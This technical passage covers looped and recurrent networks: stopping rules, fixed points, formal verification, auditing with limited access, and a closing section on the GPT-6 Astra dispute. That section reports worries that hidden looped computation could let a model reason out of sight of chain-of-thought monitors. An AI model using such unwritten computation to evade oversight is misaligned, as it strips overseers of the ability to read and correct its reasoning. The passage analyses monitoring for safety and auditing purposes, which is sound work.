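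Movahedi and colleagues' 7-million-parameter model solved 94.2 per cent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudokus. A similar-sized model without this stopping rule reportedly solved 74.7 per cent. Movahedi's model also used more loops for harder puzzles. Its stopping rule is loose. In the tests of how effort varies with difficulty, the model stopped when the largest change was less than a tenth of the largest entry in the new state. The team tested it only on puzzles and similar algorithmic tasks, so the results don't establish that it would work for language.

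Damping is risky if the oscillation is part of the computation. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) studied how one slowly fading oscillation can keep the rest of the state from settling quickly. If the other deviations would halve each loop on their own, but an oscillation that shrinks by only 5 per cent per loop keeps disturbing them, they eventually also shrink by only 5 per cent per loop. Reducing them a thousandfold then takes about 135 loops instead of 10.

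Park and Rusch tested this in the model of Movahedi and colleagues. They removed the slow oscillation once, when the state was already close to a solution, and then let the model continue normally. The state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. But when they kept suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilised, the model performed worse. The oscillation can therefore be useful early in a run, even if it only delays settling later.

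### Training a model to solve for a fixed point

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, define the model's output as a fixed point from the outset. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer proposes an output vector y₀ for each token. A smaller network T then looks for a vector y* that satisfies

y* = T(y*, y₀).

The model uses a solver that combines several past states to reach the fixed point faster than repeating T would. The solver stops when the remaining change is small enough or it reaches a maximum number of steps. Such a solver can in principle stop at an unstable fixed point that repeating T would move away from, so its convergence alone does not prove that y* is an attractor.

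The proposal y₀ serves as the injected input. In models with 60 million parameters, 99.7 per cent of tokens converged when the network received y₀ at every step, compared with 12.4 per cent when y₀ was only the starting state. Perplexity was 34.05 with the repeated input and 51.92 without it.

At 770 million parameters, an Attractor Model reached a perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The iteration helped to train the model, but after training the proposal was so close to the fixed point that one solver step gave the best results, and skipping the solver made them only slightly worse. Extra steps are then predictable because they change almost nothing.

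The results on puzzles are less certain. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that a version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme. Movahedi and colleagues tried to reproduce this figure and obtained 71.4 per cent.

### Predicting the effect of extra loops

When a looped model's state converges, an analyst can sometimes prove that extra loops won't change which token scores highest. Suppose the current state and all later ones lie within a distance δ of a fixed point. Any later state is then within 2δ of the current one. If moving the state by one unit changes the gap between the top token's score and any other token's by at most K, extra loops can change that gap by at most 2Kδ. The top token therefore stays the same if it leads every other token by more than 2Kδ. An analyst can measure these gaps, but guaranteeing δ requires a bound on how strongly the update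 contracts near the fixed point.

Predicting a whole answer is harder, because every new token changes the prompt and therefore the fixed points that follow. If extra loops independently change each token with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 300 tokens changes is about 26 per cent. A single changed token may be harmless, but a changed digit in a calculation could make the answer wrong.

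### Settling on a wrong answer

A looped model's state can settle even when its answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues trained looped transformers with a single repeated layer to add four-digit numbers, using four loops in training. When the layer normalised its output, the state stayed bounded, but with more loops it settled in states that gave wrong sums. Adding a closing layer clustered the final states more tightly but did not improve the answers. When the layer normalised only the input to its attention and feed-forward parts, the model gave correct answers for a few more loops, but then the state grew and accuracy collapsed.

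A single problem can also have both right and wrong fixed points, as Ren and Liu report in a 2026 analysis of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle solver with two recurrent modules that run at different speeds. A rule that stops the loop when the state stops changing then cannot distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one. Park and Rusch describe Equilibrium Reasoners, another family of puzzle solvers, which start from several different states to explore different basins. For a Sudoku, a program can then check each completed grid against the rules. Most questions people ask a language model have no such check, and several starts could agree on a wrong answer just because it has a large basin.

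### One answer by different routes

The final state also does not show how the model reached it. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes looped transformers that learned to follow arrows through a graph. Given a starting node, each model had to name the node eight steps away, and training checked only this final answer. One model repeated its two-layer block eight times and another six times.

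The six-loop model cannot follow one arrow per loop, because it has fewer loops than steps. The experimenters applied the readout after every loop and found that the models could reach the same target through different sequences of intermediate nodes. Once the state has settled, every further loop gives the same readout, whichever route led there. To find out which procedure a model uses, an analyst therefore has to examine the states before it settles and test the proposed procedure by intervening on them.

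## Verifying a recurrent network formally

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds on every run in a specified set, whereas tests cover only the runs someone has tried. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) define a verification problem by the allowed inputs, the network, the property and the number of steps the proof must cover. Their networks always start from a state of zero, but a problem can also allow a range of starting states. The most common property is robustness, meaning that the network gives the same answer when each input changes by no more than a set amount.

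A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Most methods that scale beyond tiny recurrent networks are sound but incomplete, so when they fail to prove a property, it may still be true.

### Unrolling for a fixed number of steps

If the proof has to cover only T steps, an analyst can make T copies of the network and feed the state of each copy into the next. This unrolling produces an ordinary feed-forward network, for which verifiers already exist. But verifying networks of rectified linear units is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of the known exact methods grows exponentially with the number of units. Each additional step adds another copy of all the recurrent units. On one small network, an unrolling tool that Jacoby and colleagues tested had not finished a 180-step problem after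 24 hours.

A proof that a property holds for T steps also doesn't show that it holds at step T + 1. In the earlier pulse example, a constant input of 0.6 took 12 steps to flip the one-unit network's negative memory. Because w is positive, smaller inputs cannot make the state higher, so this run is the worst case among all sequences of inputs up to 0.6. The property "the state stays negative" is therefore provable for 11 steps but false for 12.

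### Bounding the reachable states

It takes less computation to find a simple set that contains every reachable state. Interval arithmetic gives each unit a lower and an upper bound, then computes the next bounds from the smallest and largest input the unit could receive. If all states within the final bounds satisfy the property, so does every run. Otherwise, either the property is false or the bounds are too loose to prove it.

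The bounds can grow even while the states shrink. Consider the pair

h₁(t+1) = tanh(0.64h₁ − 0.64h₂)

h₂(t+1) = tanh(0.64h₁ + 0.64h₂).

Each update multiplies h₁² + h₂² by at most 2 × 0.64², or about 0.82. If both units start between −0.1 and 0.1, the state is within 0.02 of zero after 20 steps. Interval arithmetic, however, allows each unit an input of up to 0.128 at the first step, so the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 0.127, then to 0.162, and reaches about 0.74 after 20 steps. The bound grows because the first unit gets its largest input when h₁ = 0.1 and h₂ = −0.1, whereas the second gets its largest input when both are 0.1. No run can bring both units to their upper bounds at once, but the intervals include that combination, and the next step's bounds are calculated from those intervals.

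Linear bounds avoid much of this loss because they record how the units depend on the same inputs. They lose precision at the activation functions instead. For a rectified linear unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1, the output max(z, 0) lies between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. A verifier can replace the unit with these two lines and substitute backwards through the unrolled network until it has bounded the output by linear functions of the inputs. But the lines are 0.5 apart, and every unit whose input could be either positive or negative adds a gap of this kind.

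The recurrent weights then carry the gaps into all later steps. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds 0.001, the error is 0.026 after 10 steps and about 18 after 45. In practice the error can grow faster, because wider bounds leave more units with an uncertain sign. If each step multiplied the error by 0.9 instead, it would never exceed 0.01.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) extended linear bounds to plain recurrent networks and to gated ones (LSTMs and GRUs). Gated networks multiply two varying quantities, so the method encloses each product between two planes instead of two lines. It then searches for the largest change to the input at each step for which the bounds still guarantee the original answer. The table gives averages, measured in Euclidean distance, for plain 64-unit networks that classify handwritten digits.

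| Steps | Largest change proved harmless | Smallest harmful change found by an attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.249 | 1.707 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.111 | 1.145 | 10 |
| 14 | 0.053 | 0.928 | 18 |

For each image, the smallest change that alters the network's answer lies between the largest change the method proved harmless and the smallest the attack found. From 4 to 14 steps, the average change proved harmless shrank almost fivefold, while the average change found by the attack shrank by less than half. The gap probably grew in large part because the bounds became looser, though the attack may also have missed smaller changes on longer sequences. The calculation was also slow, taking Ko and colleagues about four hours for 1,000 samples on LSTMs at 4 steps and a day at 14, using 16 graphics processors.

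Newer methods fit the planes more closely. Earlier verifiers chose the upper and lower planes separately. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose them together to reduce the volume and surface area of the solid between them. They tested their verifier, DeepPrism, on LSTMs that classify digits, with a perturbation of 0.012. The strongest earlier method they compared it with was Prover, from 2021.

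| LSTM | Steps | Verified by Prover | Verified by DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 32 units | 4 | 45% | 83% |
| 3 layers, 32 units each | 4 | 25% | 59% |
| 1 layer, 128 units | 4 | 86% | 93% |
| 1 layer, 32 units | 7 | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism took about a fifth longer than Prover on the first network. Its advantage in the share of samples verified was much smaller on spoken commands, where it verified 46 per cent at the quietest perturbation and Prover verified 44 per cent. Both verified 3 per cent when the perturbation was 20 decibels louder.

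On film reviews, DeepPrism verified 84 per cent of samples at a perturbation of 0.05 and 2 per cent at 0.15. The perturbations are small changes to the vectors that represent the text. Replacing a word with a synonym can move its vector much further, so these proofs do not show that the classifier is robust to rewording.

Splitting the problem by the sign of a rectified linear unit's input, as in the exact search for fixed points, also tightens the bounds. This removes the gap for that unit, but k splits can produce 2ᵏ cases. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, therefore split only the few units that seem to influence the answer most, starting with the earliest steps because errors there pass through all later ones.

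Lin and Hong tested plain networks of 16 to 128 units on sequences of up to 45 steps. For each of 50 samples, they raised the perturbation in increments of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed, then checked whether splitting could restore the proof at that size. For rectified linear networks with 64 units, splitting restored it for 32 samples at 8 steps but only 12 at 32 steps. For tanh networks with 128 units that read pen strokes, it did so for 3 samples at 30 steps and 1 at 45. Each success means the provable perturbation grew by at least one increment, which may be a very small improvement. They also tried small LSTMs, with at most 32 units and 7 steps.

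### Finding a set the state cannot leave

A proof that a property holds for unlimited time can use an invariant set, which contains all the starting states and which the network cannot leave under any allowed input. If every state in the set satisfies the property, the network always satisfies it.

For the one-unit network with w = 2 and a bias between −0.3 and 0.3, the states from 0.7 to 1 form an invariant set. Because tanh is increasing, the lowest state and the lowest bias give the lowest possible next state, tanh(2 × 0.7 − 0.3) = tanh(1.1), or about 0.80. This is above 0.7, and tanh never exceeds 1, so the next state is also in the set. By induction, the state stays there even if the bias changes at every step. The proof also works with any lower limit from about 0.31 to 0.908. These two values are the upper two fixed points of the network at a bias of −0.3.

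The set of all states that satisfy a property is often not invariant. Suppose the state must never fall below 0.25. From 0.25, a bias of −0.3 gives tanh(0.2), or about 0.197, so the set of states at or above 0.25 is not invariant. Runs that start at 0.7 or above still meet the requirement, but proving this requires finding the smaller invariant set of states at or above 0.7.

Jacoby and colleagues automate the search by allowing bounds that grow linearly with time. In their running example, a rectified linear unit starts at zero and at each step adds an input between −3 and 3 to its previous value. If its value is at most 3(t − 1) after t − 1 steps, it is at most 3t after the next step, so it cannot reach 16 within five steps. For larger networks, an optimisation program generates a candidate slope for each unit's bounds, and a feed-forward verifier checks that one update preserves them all.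 The verifier needs only one copy of the network, with time as an additional input. This method solved the 180-step problem in 2.5 seconds.

They then tried 2,850 problems on six speaker-recognition networks, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps and input changes of up to 0.01. The method found proofs for 67 per cent of them, with a median time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of about 95 minutes. The networks had about 220 units each, but only 2 to 8 units in each of one or two layers were recurrent. Each problem also covered only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, so a proof does not rule out one of the other 18 doing so. The method succeeded less often on longer sequences because its linear bounds kept growing while the actual states generally did not.

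Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, computed exact reachable sets where they could. Their network has seven rectified linear units and takes 110 steps to classify a pattern of dots as moving left or right. Its reachable states form a collection of polytopes, shapes with flat faces, and each update can cut them into more pieces. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that exact methods of this kind are limited to small networks. To avoid following every piece, Zhang and colleagues enlarged a polytope until one update mapped it into itself. If the enlarged polytope was also safe, they did not need to follow it further.

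One property they checked is that the network outputs the correct direction whenever all the evidence it receives lies within a given range on one side of zero. They tested 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each. Interval arithmetic alone settled 19 of them, and the version with invariant sets settled 27. In the remaining three, the polytopes had about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. A tool that represents the sets differently settled each of those three in half a second. The analysis also found real errors in the network, which violated the property in three of the 30 ranges.

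### Finding a quantity that always decreases

Invariant sets show where the state stays, but not that it converges. To prove convergence, an analyst can look for a certificate, which is a continuous function that is zero at a fixed point and, everywhere else, is positive and decreases with each update. If the update map is continuous and the states are bounded, such a function proves that every run converges to the fixed point. The energy functions of symmetric networks are related, but they can have several minima, so different runs may end in different states.

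The usual search starts with a formula that has adjustable coefficients. Take the tanh network with the triangular weight matrix from the discussion of contraction:

h₁(t+1) = tanh(0.5h₁ + 2h₂)

h₂(t+1) = tanh(0.5h₂).

The simplest candidate, h₁² + h₂², fails because one update can roughly double the length of a small state. Now try V = h₁² + c h₂². Leaving out tanh for the moment, one update lowers V by

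0.75h₁² − 2h₁h₂ + (0.75c − 4)h₂².

This is positive for every nonzero state when c is above about 7.1, so c = 8 works. Applying tanh moves each unit closer to zero, which lowers V further. V = h₁² + 8h₂² therefore proves that every run ends at zero. For larger linear systems, standard software can find the coefficients of a quadratic V efficiently, because the problem is a convex optimisation. If a quadratic isn't flexible enough, one can train a second neural network to represent V and use a feed-forward verifier to check that V always decreases. The check covers a single update, so it doesn't require unrolling the network.

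When a network has more than one attractor, no certificate can cover its whole state space, but one can still cover an invariant set. In the set from 0.7 to 1, the slope of the one-unit map is at most 2(1 − 0.80²), or about 0.72, for every allowed bias. Two runs in that set with the same biases therefore get at least 28 per cent closer at every step. The network as a whole has two memories, but within this set it has exactly one stable response to each sequence of biases.

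### Networks that simulate computers

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each unit in these networks applies the function σ(z), which equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. A network of 886 such units can run any program.

The construction stores unlimited memory in the digits of a few numbers. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, and two stacks of bits can represent the tape on either side of its reading head. If a stack contains the bits b₁, b₂ and so on from the top down, one unit can store it as

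q = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/16 + …,

with q = 0 for an empty stack. The top bit is σ(4q − 2), because q is at most 1/2 when the top bit is 0 and at least 3/4 when it is 1. To remove the top bit b₁, the network computes 4q − 2b₁ − 1, and to add a new bit b, it computes q/4 + (2b + 1)/4. For example, a 1 on top of a 0 gives q = 0.8125. The top bit is σ(1.25) = 1, and removing it leaves 0.25, which represents a single 0. Other units keep track of the program's current instruction and select the operation.

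Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. It follows that no algorithm can decide for every such network and starting state whether a chosen unit ever switches on. Small systems can be undecidable too. According to *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026), Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon showed that piecewise-linear maps of two numbers can simulate Turing machines, so almost any question about the long-run behaviour of a single trajectory of these maps is undecidable.

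A question about all trajectories can be undecidable even though it doesn't require following any particular computation. In *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable*, Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2001) studied networks of the form x(t+1) = sat(Ax(t)), where sat limits each number to the range from −1 to 1. They proved that no algorithm can decide for every rational matrix A whether all starting states converge to zero.

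In outline, a proof that global convergence is undecidable starts from a 1966 theorem by Philip Hooper. He showed that no algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine halts from every possible configuration, whatever is on its tape. The ordinary halting problem is too narrow here because global convergence also concerns states that encode configurations the program never reaches from its normal start. Given a machine, one builds a network that simulates it and sends every halting configuration to zero. The network must also send to zero every state that encodes no configuration, which is difficult because a continuous update cannot switch abruptly between valid and invalid states. All runs then converge to zero exactly when the machine halts from every configuration, so an algorithm for deciding global convergence would contradict Hooper's theorem.

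Blondel and colleagues proved the same for continuous piecewise-linear maps of three numbers. A network of rectified linear units can compute any such map if its update has enough hidden layers, so a three-number state is enough for undecidability. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (2026) reports a related observation by Korda that no algorithm can decide in general whether a linear system controlled by a small rectified linear network is stable.

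Every saturated linear network that converges still has a finite proof that it does. States near zero never reach the limits of sat, so they follow the linear rule x(t+1) = Ax(t), and convergence requires A to have a spectral radius below 1. A quadratic certificate then proves convergence within a small region around zero. All states lie in a closed, bounded box after the first step, so if every run enters that region, they all do so within some fixed number of steps T. Unrolling the network for T steps with exact arithmetic completes the proof. But no algorithm can compute an upper bound on T from the weights, because that would decide whether the network converges, which is undecidable. An analyst whose attempts fail at 1,000 steps can't tell whether the network fails to converge or just needs more steps.

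### Finite precision

The Turing machine construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, which real networks don't have. Each stored bit takes two binary digits, so a double-precision number, with 53 significant binary digits, can hold a stack of only about 26 bits. A network running on a computer with finite memory also has finitely many states. Under constant input, one can in principle follow the network from each state until a state repeats, and so determine every attractor and basin.

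Checking every state is possible only for the smallest networks. One unit stored in 32 bits has at most about 4.3 billion states, which a computer could check in a few seconds at a billion updates per second. Two units have up to 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states and would take about 585 years. The seven-unit network of Zhang and colleagues would have up to about 10⁶⁷ states.

Patrik Floréen and Pekka Orponen showed around 1990 that cleverer algorithms are unlikely to avoid this problem in general. They studied Hopfield's on-off networks with symmetric weights, whose energy function guarantees that they settle when units update one at a time. Counting the fixed points is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. The attraction radius of a memory is the largest number of units that can be flipped, in any combination, with the network still returning to that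 memory. Computing it is NP-hard. If all units update together, the largest number of flips that one update can always correct is easy to compute, but finding the number for two updates is already NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves the NP-hard problems efficiently in every case.

A proof also may not hold exactly for the running program, because most proofs treat the states as exact real numbers and the program rounds them. The invariant set from 0.7 to 1 has a wide margin, since its lowest next state is 0.80 and single-precision rounding errors are around 10⁻⁷. Certificates have no such margin close to the fixed point, where the decrease in V eventually becomes smaller than the rounding error. For the program, the proof then shows only that the state gets very close to the fixed point, where it might still alternate between neighbouring floating-point numbers.

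Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are also sensitive to rounding and other numerical errors in the verification tools they used, though they consider these errors insignificant. They tried a tool that uses exact arithmetic, but it took more than 20 hours on variants of the property about consistent evidence.

### What the hardness results leave open

Undecidability rules out a method that works on every network in a class, and NP-hardness rules out a fast one. A particular network can still have a short proof, such as the one-line argument for the one-unit memory. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* also points out that an undecidable problem can become decidable when restricted to a smaller class. Networks that contract by construction are such a class, because their convergence under constant input follows from the architecture.

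Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Zhang and colleagues adapted a training method for this purpose before verifying their network, and they report that it greatly reduced the network's size without harming its performance on the main task. Where no proof is feasible, sampling can put an upper bound on how often failures occur in a stated distribution, but it cannot rule out rare failures.

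Scale is the immediate obstacle to verifying large trained networks. The experiments of Lin and Hong stop at 128 units and 45 steps, and many of their proofs fail even at that size. A looped language model's state contains thousands of numbers per token, and attention multiplies varying quantities together, as LSTM gates do. Proving that such a model gives the same answer for every small change to a long prompt is far beyond these methods. It may be more practical to prove a narrower claim, such as that extra loops cannot change the top token for one fixed prompt, because the proof then has to cover only a small region around one state.

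## Auditing a recurrent network with limited access

Most of the methods so far assume that the analyst has the network's weights and can run it at will. An outside auditor may have only recordings of its internal states, or only its outputs. With less access, the auditor can draw only weaker conclusions, and collecting more data of the same kind does not always solve this.

### What to request

The auditor first needs a precise claim to check. "The network settles" is too vague to check until the developer specifies which numbers make up the state, and which inputs and how many steps the claim covers. What other evidence the auditor should request depends on their level of access.

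| Access | Further evidence to request | Strongest conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The update map exactly as it runs, including its numerical precision; the developer's convergence rates and how they measure distance | A proof that covers every allowed run, if the network's structure permits one |
| Recordings of states | The inputs; the choice of starting states; which units the recordings include and how often; runs with deliberate disturbances; runs past the trained number of steps | Measured behaviour of the recorded runs, and a tested hypothesis about the rest |
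| Outputs only | All settings; long runs; pairs of runs with different beginnings and identical later inputs | Disproof of a claim by a counterexample, or an upper limit on how often failures occur in the tested distribution |

An auditor who has the weights may still not get an answer, because verifiers fail on many networks, and for some classes no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network converges. The auditor should also replay some logged runs to check that the product uses the same weights, since a proof about one set is no use if the product runs on another.

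A claim of convergence should include a rate, which an auditor with recordings can estimate from successive steps. Suppose a looped model's state moves by 0.1, 0.08 and 0.064 in three successive loops. Each step is 0.8 times the previous one. If that ratio persists, the remaining distance is at most 0.256, by the stopping rule for contracting networks. If the model is drifting, the ratio may rise towards 1. In the earlier example of a state that moves by 1/r in loop r, the ratio is 0.97 at loop 32 and 0.99 at loop 128. A recording that stops at the trained number of loops may be too short to show the difference, so the auditor should ask for runs several times as long.

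An auditor who sees only a network's outputs can still disprove some claims about its dynamics. Suppose a developer claims that every update shrinks the distance between any two states to at most 0.9 times its previous value, that no two states are more than 2 apart, and that outputs never differ by more than the states that produce them. If so, two runs that started differently must give outputs within 2 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, of each other after 100 steps of identical input. A single pair of runs whose outputs still differ by 0.01 at that point disproves the claim.

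Matching outputs from a million pairs of runs would not rule out a later difference, because part of the state may not have affected the output yet. For example, a unit that starts at 0, adds 0.0001 to itself at every step, and changes the output only when it passes 1 has no visible effect for 10,000 steps. The auditor can still use the sampling bound to put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for runs of the tested length from the tested distribution.

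### Rebuilding a network from recordings

An auditor who has recordings but no weights can train a second network to reproduce them and then analyse that network. Durstewitz and colleagues call this dynamical systems reconstruction. The second network learns to predict each recorded state from the previous one, then runs freely so that the auditor can compare its long-run statistics with those of the recordings. If they match, the auditor can search the second network for fixed points or compute its Lyapunov exponents. Ideally, the two systems are topologically conjugate over the whole state space, but researchers often have to accept a match within one basin of attraction.

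If the recordings leave out part of the state, earlier or later values of the recorded part can sometimes replace it. Take the pair of tanh units from the first section that circles zero, and suppose that the auditor records only the first unit. Rearranging its update rule gives the second unit's value:

h₂(t) = [0.9h₁(t) − artanh(h₁(t+1))] / 0.6.

Two successive values of h₁ therefore determine the whole state. Using successive values in this way is called delay embedding. Durstewitz and colleagues report that with delay embedding, partial recordings generally do not harm reconstruction much. The technique cannot recover a unit that has no effect on the recorded ones.

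### Recordings from one basin

Suppose an auditor records the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t)) many times, always from a positive starting state. Every run ends at 0.958. The rule h(t+1) = tanh(2|h(t)|) gives exactly the same recordings, but it also sends negative states to 0.958, whereas the real network sends them to a second attractor at −0.958. The auditor cannot tell which rule is correct by recording more runs from positive states.

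Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that this problem is general. Among models flexible enough to represent any smooth system, infinitely many fit the recorded basins perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. This holds unless a single trajectory can come arbitrarily close to every state in the unseen region.

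They also ran experiments on the Duffing system, a standard oscillator model, with settings that give it two attractors. They trained three widely used kinds of model 50 times each on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced these trajectories but failed to reconstruct the other basin. Adding more data from the first basin did not help, although the same architectures learned both basins when the data covered both.

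Training can even erase an attractor a model already has. Göring and colleagues took 20 models that reproduced both basins and retrained each 20 times on data from just one. The error rose about 20-fold in the other basin but stayed largely the same in the one used for retraining. The usual starting weights also favour a single attractor. In the family of networks they examined, small random weights gave one resting state, and larger ones gave more attractors but made training almost impossible. An auditor who finds a single attractor in a reconstruction has therefore learned little about whether the original network has others.

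An auditor who knows that the network has the form h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t) + b) can remove the ambiguity, because each recorded step gives a linear equation in w and b, artanh(h(t+1)) = w h(t) + b. The steps from 0.1 to 0.197 and from 0.197 to 0.375 are enough to find w = 2 and b = 0, and the unseen negative memory follows from the formula. A recording of the network at rest is not enough to find w and b, because every step gives the same equation. For example, w = 1 and b = 0.958 would also keep the state at 0.958, but that network has only one attractor.

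Göring and colleagues prove a similar result for methods that build equations from a supplied list of terms. One trajectory is enough if the list contains the right terms and the trajectory does not satisfy an extra equation relating those terms, as a resting state does. When they left the cubic term of the Duffing system off the list, the reconstruction was at best locally correct.

An auditor of an artificial network should therefore request the architecture along with the recordings. In a fully recorded tanh network of 1,000 units, each unit has 1,001 unknowns (1,000 incoming weights and a bias). If the recorded states all lie in a plane, they determine only how the network responds within that plane. In the pulse-memory networks described earlier, pulses switched the memory by pushing the state out of such a plane, so a recording without pulses would miss the switching mechanism.

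### Recordings of a few units

Partial recordings can also suggest the wrong mechanism. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated two circuits that add up an input over time. One used a line attractor, and the other used a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity passes the signal to the next and none sustains itself. They recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five internal variables.

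Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well and appeared to show a line attractor. An earlier study had proposed scoring this by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest, and treated any score above 1 as an approximate line attractor. Both fits scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest. But every eigenvalue of the chain's weight matrix is zero, so all its time constants are equal and its true score is 0.

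Qian and colleagues derive the error exactly for linear networks driven by independent noise. If B is the true weight matrix, S is the covariance matrix of all the units, and P selects the recorded ones, then a long recording fitted without regularisation gives

Â = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ)⁻¹.

If the auditor records only the last unit of a chain, the formula divides the covariance between that unit and the one driving it by the recorded unit's variance. In a chain of 100 units, this gives a self-weight of 0.91, although the true value is 0. The fitted unit's time constant is therefore 11 times the real one. In a chain of 10,000 units, it is 113 times the real one. The last unit changes slowly because its input has passed through many others, but in the fitted model the slowness comes from the unit's feedback to itself.

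The auditor can expose the mistake by directly disturbing the last unit of the 100-unit chain. The deviation then fades at the unit's own rate, 11 times faster than the fitted model predicts.

The errors can be worse with nonlinear networks. Qian and colleagues simulated low-rank tanh networks and recorded 5 or 10 per cent of the units. Four fitting methods produced limit cycles that the original networks did not have, and adding units to the fitted network to represent the unrecorded ones did not remove the problem. Symmetric networks were less prone to such errors, and fitting correctly recovered a true symmetric line attractor from 5 per cent of the units. We would therefore expect a reconstruction to show a line attractor if the network had one, but reconstructions of some networks without one also show it.

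Qian and colleagues also found that delay embedding did not appear to distinguish their two circuits. This is consistent with Durstewitz and colleagues, because the embedding theorems concern the shape of the trajectories, and circuits with different wiring can produce nearly the same shape. For similar reasons, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) warns that a good fit to recorded activity can be an unreliable sign that a model has captured the dynamics. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026), a test on a classic model of the nerve impulse, argues that even recovering the hidden states does not show that a model has the right mechanism.

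Information about the wiring can prevent some of these errors. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes reconstructions of a simulated zebrafish brain. One model received a list of which connections existed between two groups of neurons, but not their strengths, and it recovered the pattern of their signs and sizes. A model without the list largely failed to find these connections and relied on spurious feedback within one group. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that recording a small number of neurons is enough to predict the unrecorded ones well above chance when the wiring is known, but that the prediction fails when it is unknown.

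*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions that guarantee that data that include deliberate disturbances determine the hidden states up to an affine transformation (a linear change of coordinates plus a shift). One condition is that different hidden states must produce different noise-free recordings, which may not hold if some recording channels are left out.

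Neuroscientists can usually record only a fraction of a circuit, but the developer of an artificial network can record every unit. An auditor should therefore ask for the network's full state and treat a summary or projection of it as a partial recording.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information had reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that the technique applies to only part of the architecture. OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited its use so that the model's reasoning stays legible. On 9 September, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still called the details of the architecture rumours.

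The report caused alarm because developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A looped model can do more computation before each token without leaving any text. But looping does not by itself remove the chain of thought, because the model still writes one token after another. An ordinary transformer also computes between tokens without leaving a readable record.

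Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the design by saying that Astra's computational depth, the number of layers information passes through in sequence, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have up to 200. It could have 200 different layers, or 20 opening layers, a block of 40 that runs four times, and 20 closing layers. Both designs allow the same number of unwritten steps before the next token, so by this argument modest looping is no worse for monitoring than an ordinary deeper model. OpenAI has not published the number of loops in these reports, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives only an outsider's guess of three or four.

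The critics worried mainly about what would come next. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. He feared that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively and make monitoring impossible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked him to lead work on an industry standard.

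If Pachocki's figure is right, his argument is a good answer to the claim that Astra's loop hides far more reasoning than an ordinary model could. It does not address the worry about precedent, because a limit on one model's depth does not apply to its successors or competitors. An auditor would also need to know how OpenAI counts depth. If each loop uses only what was computed for earlier tokens up to that same loop, the number of loops limits the number of unwritten steps. But if the first loop for a new token can use the output of the previous token's final loop, unwritten computation can continue from token to token, and the depth of a single token no longer limits it.

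OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. It does not mention looping. Pachocki has said that he expects monitoring to become more difficult for reasons unrelated to such architectural changes. The decline alone therefore does not show whether looping made Astra harder to monitor, since the two models also differ in other ways. A fairer test would compare models trained the same way with and without the loop. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture, which could settle how many loops Astra uses and what passes between tokens.

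### Stable and readable are different properties

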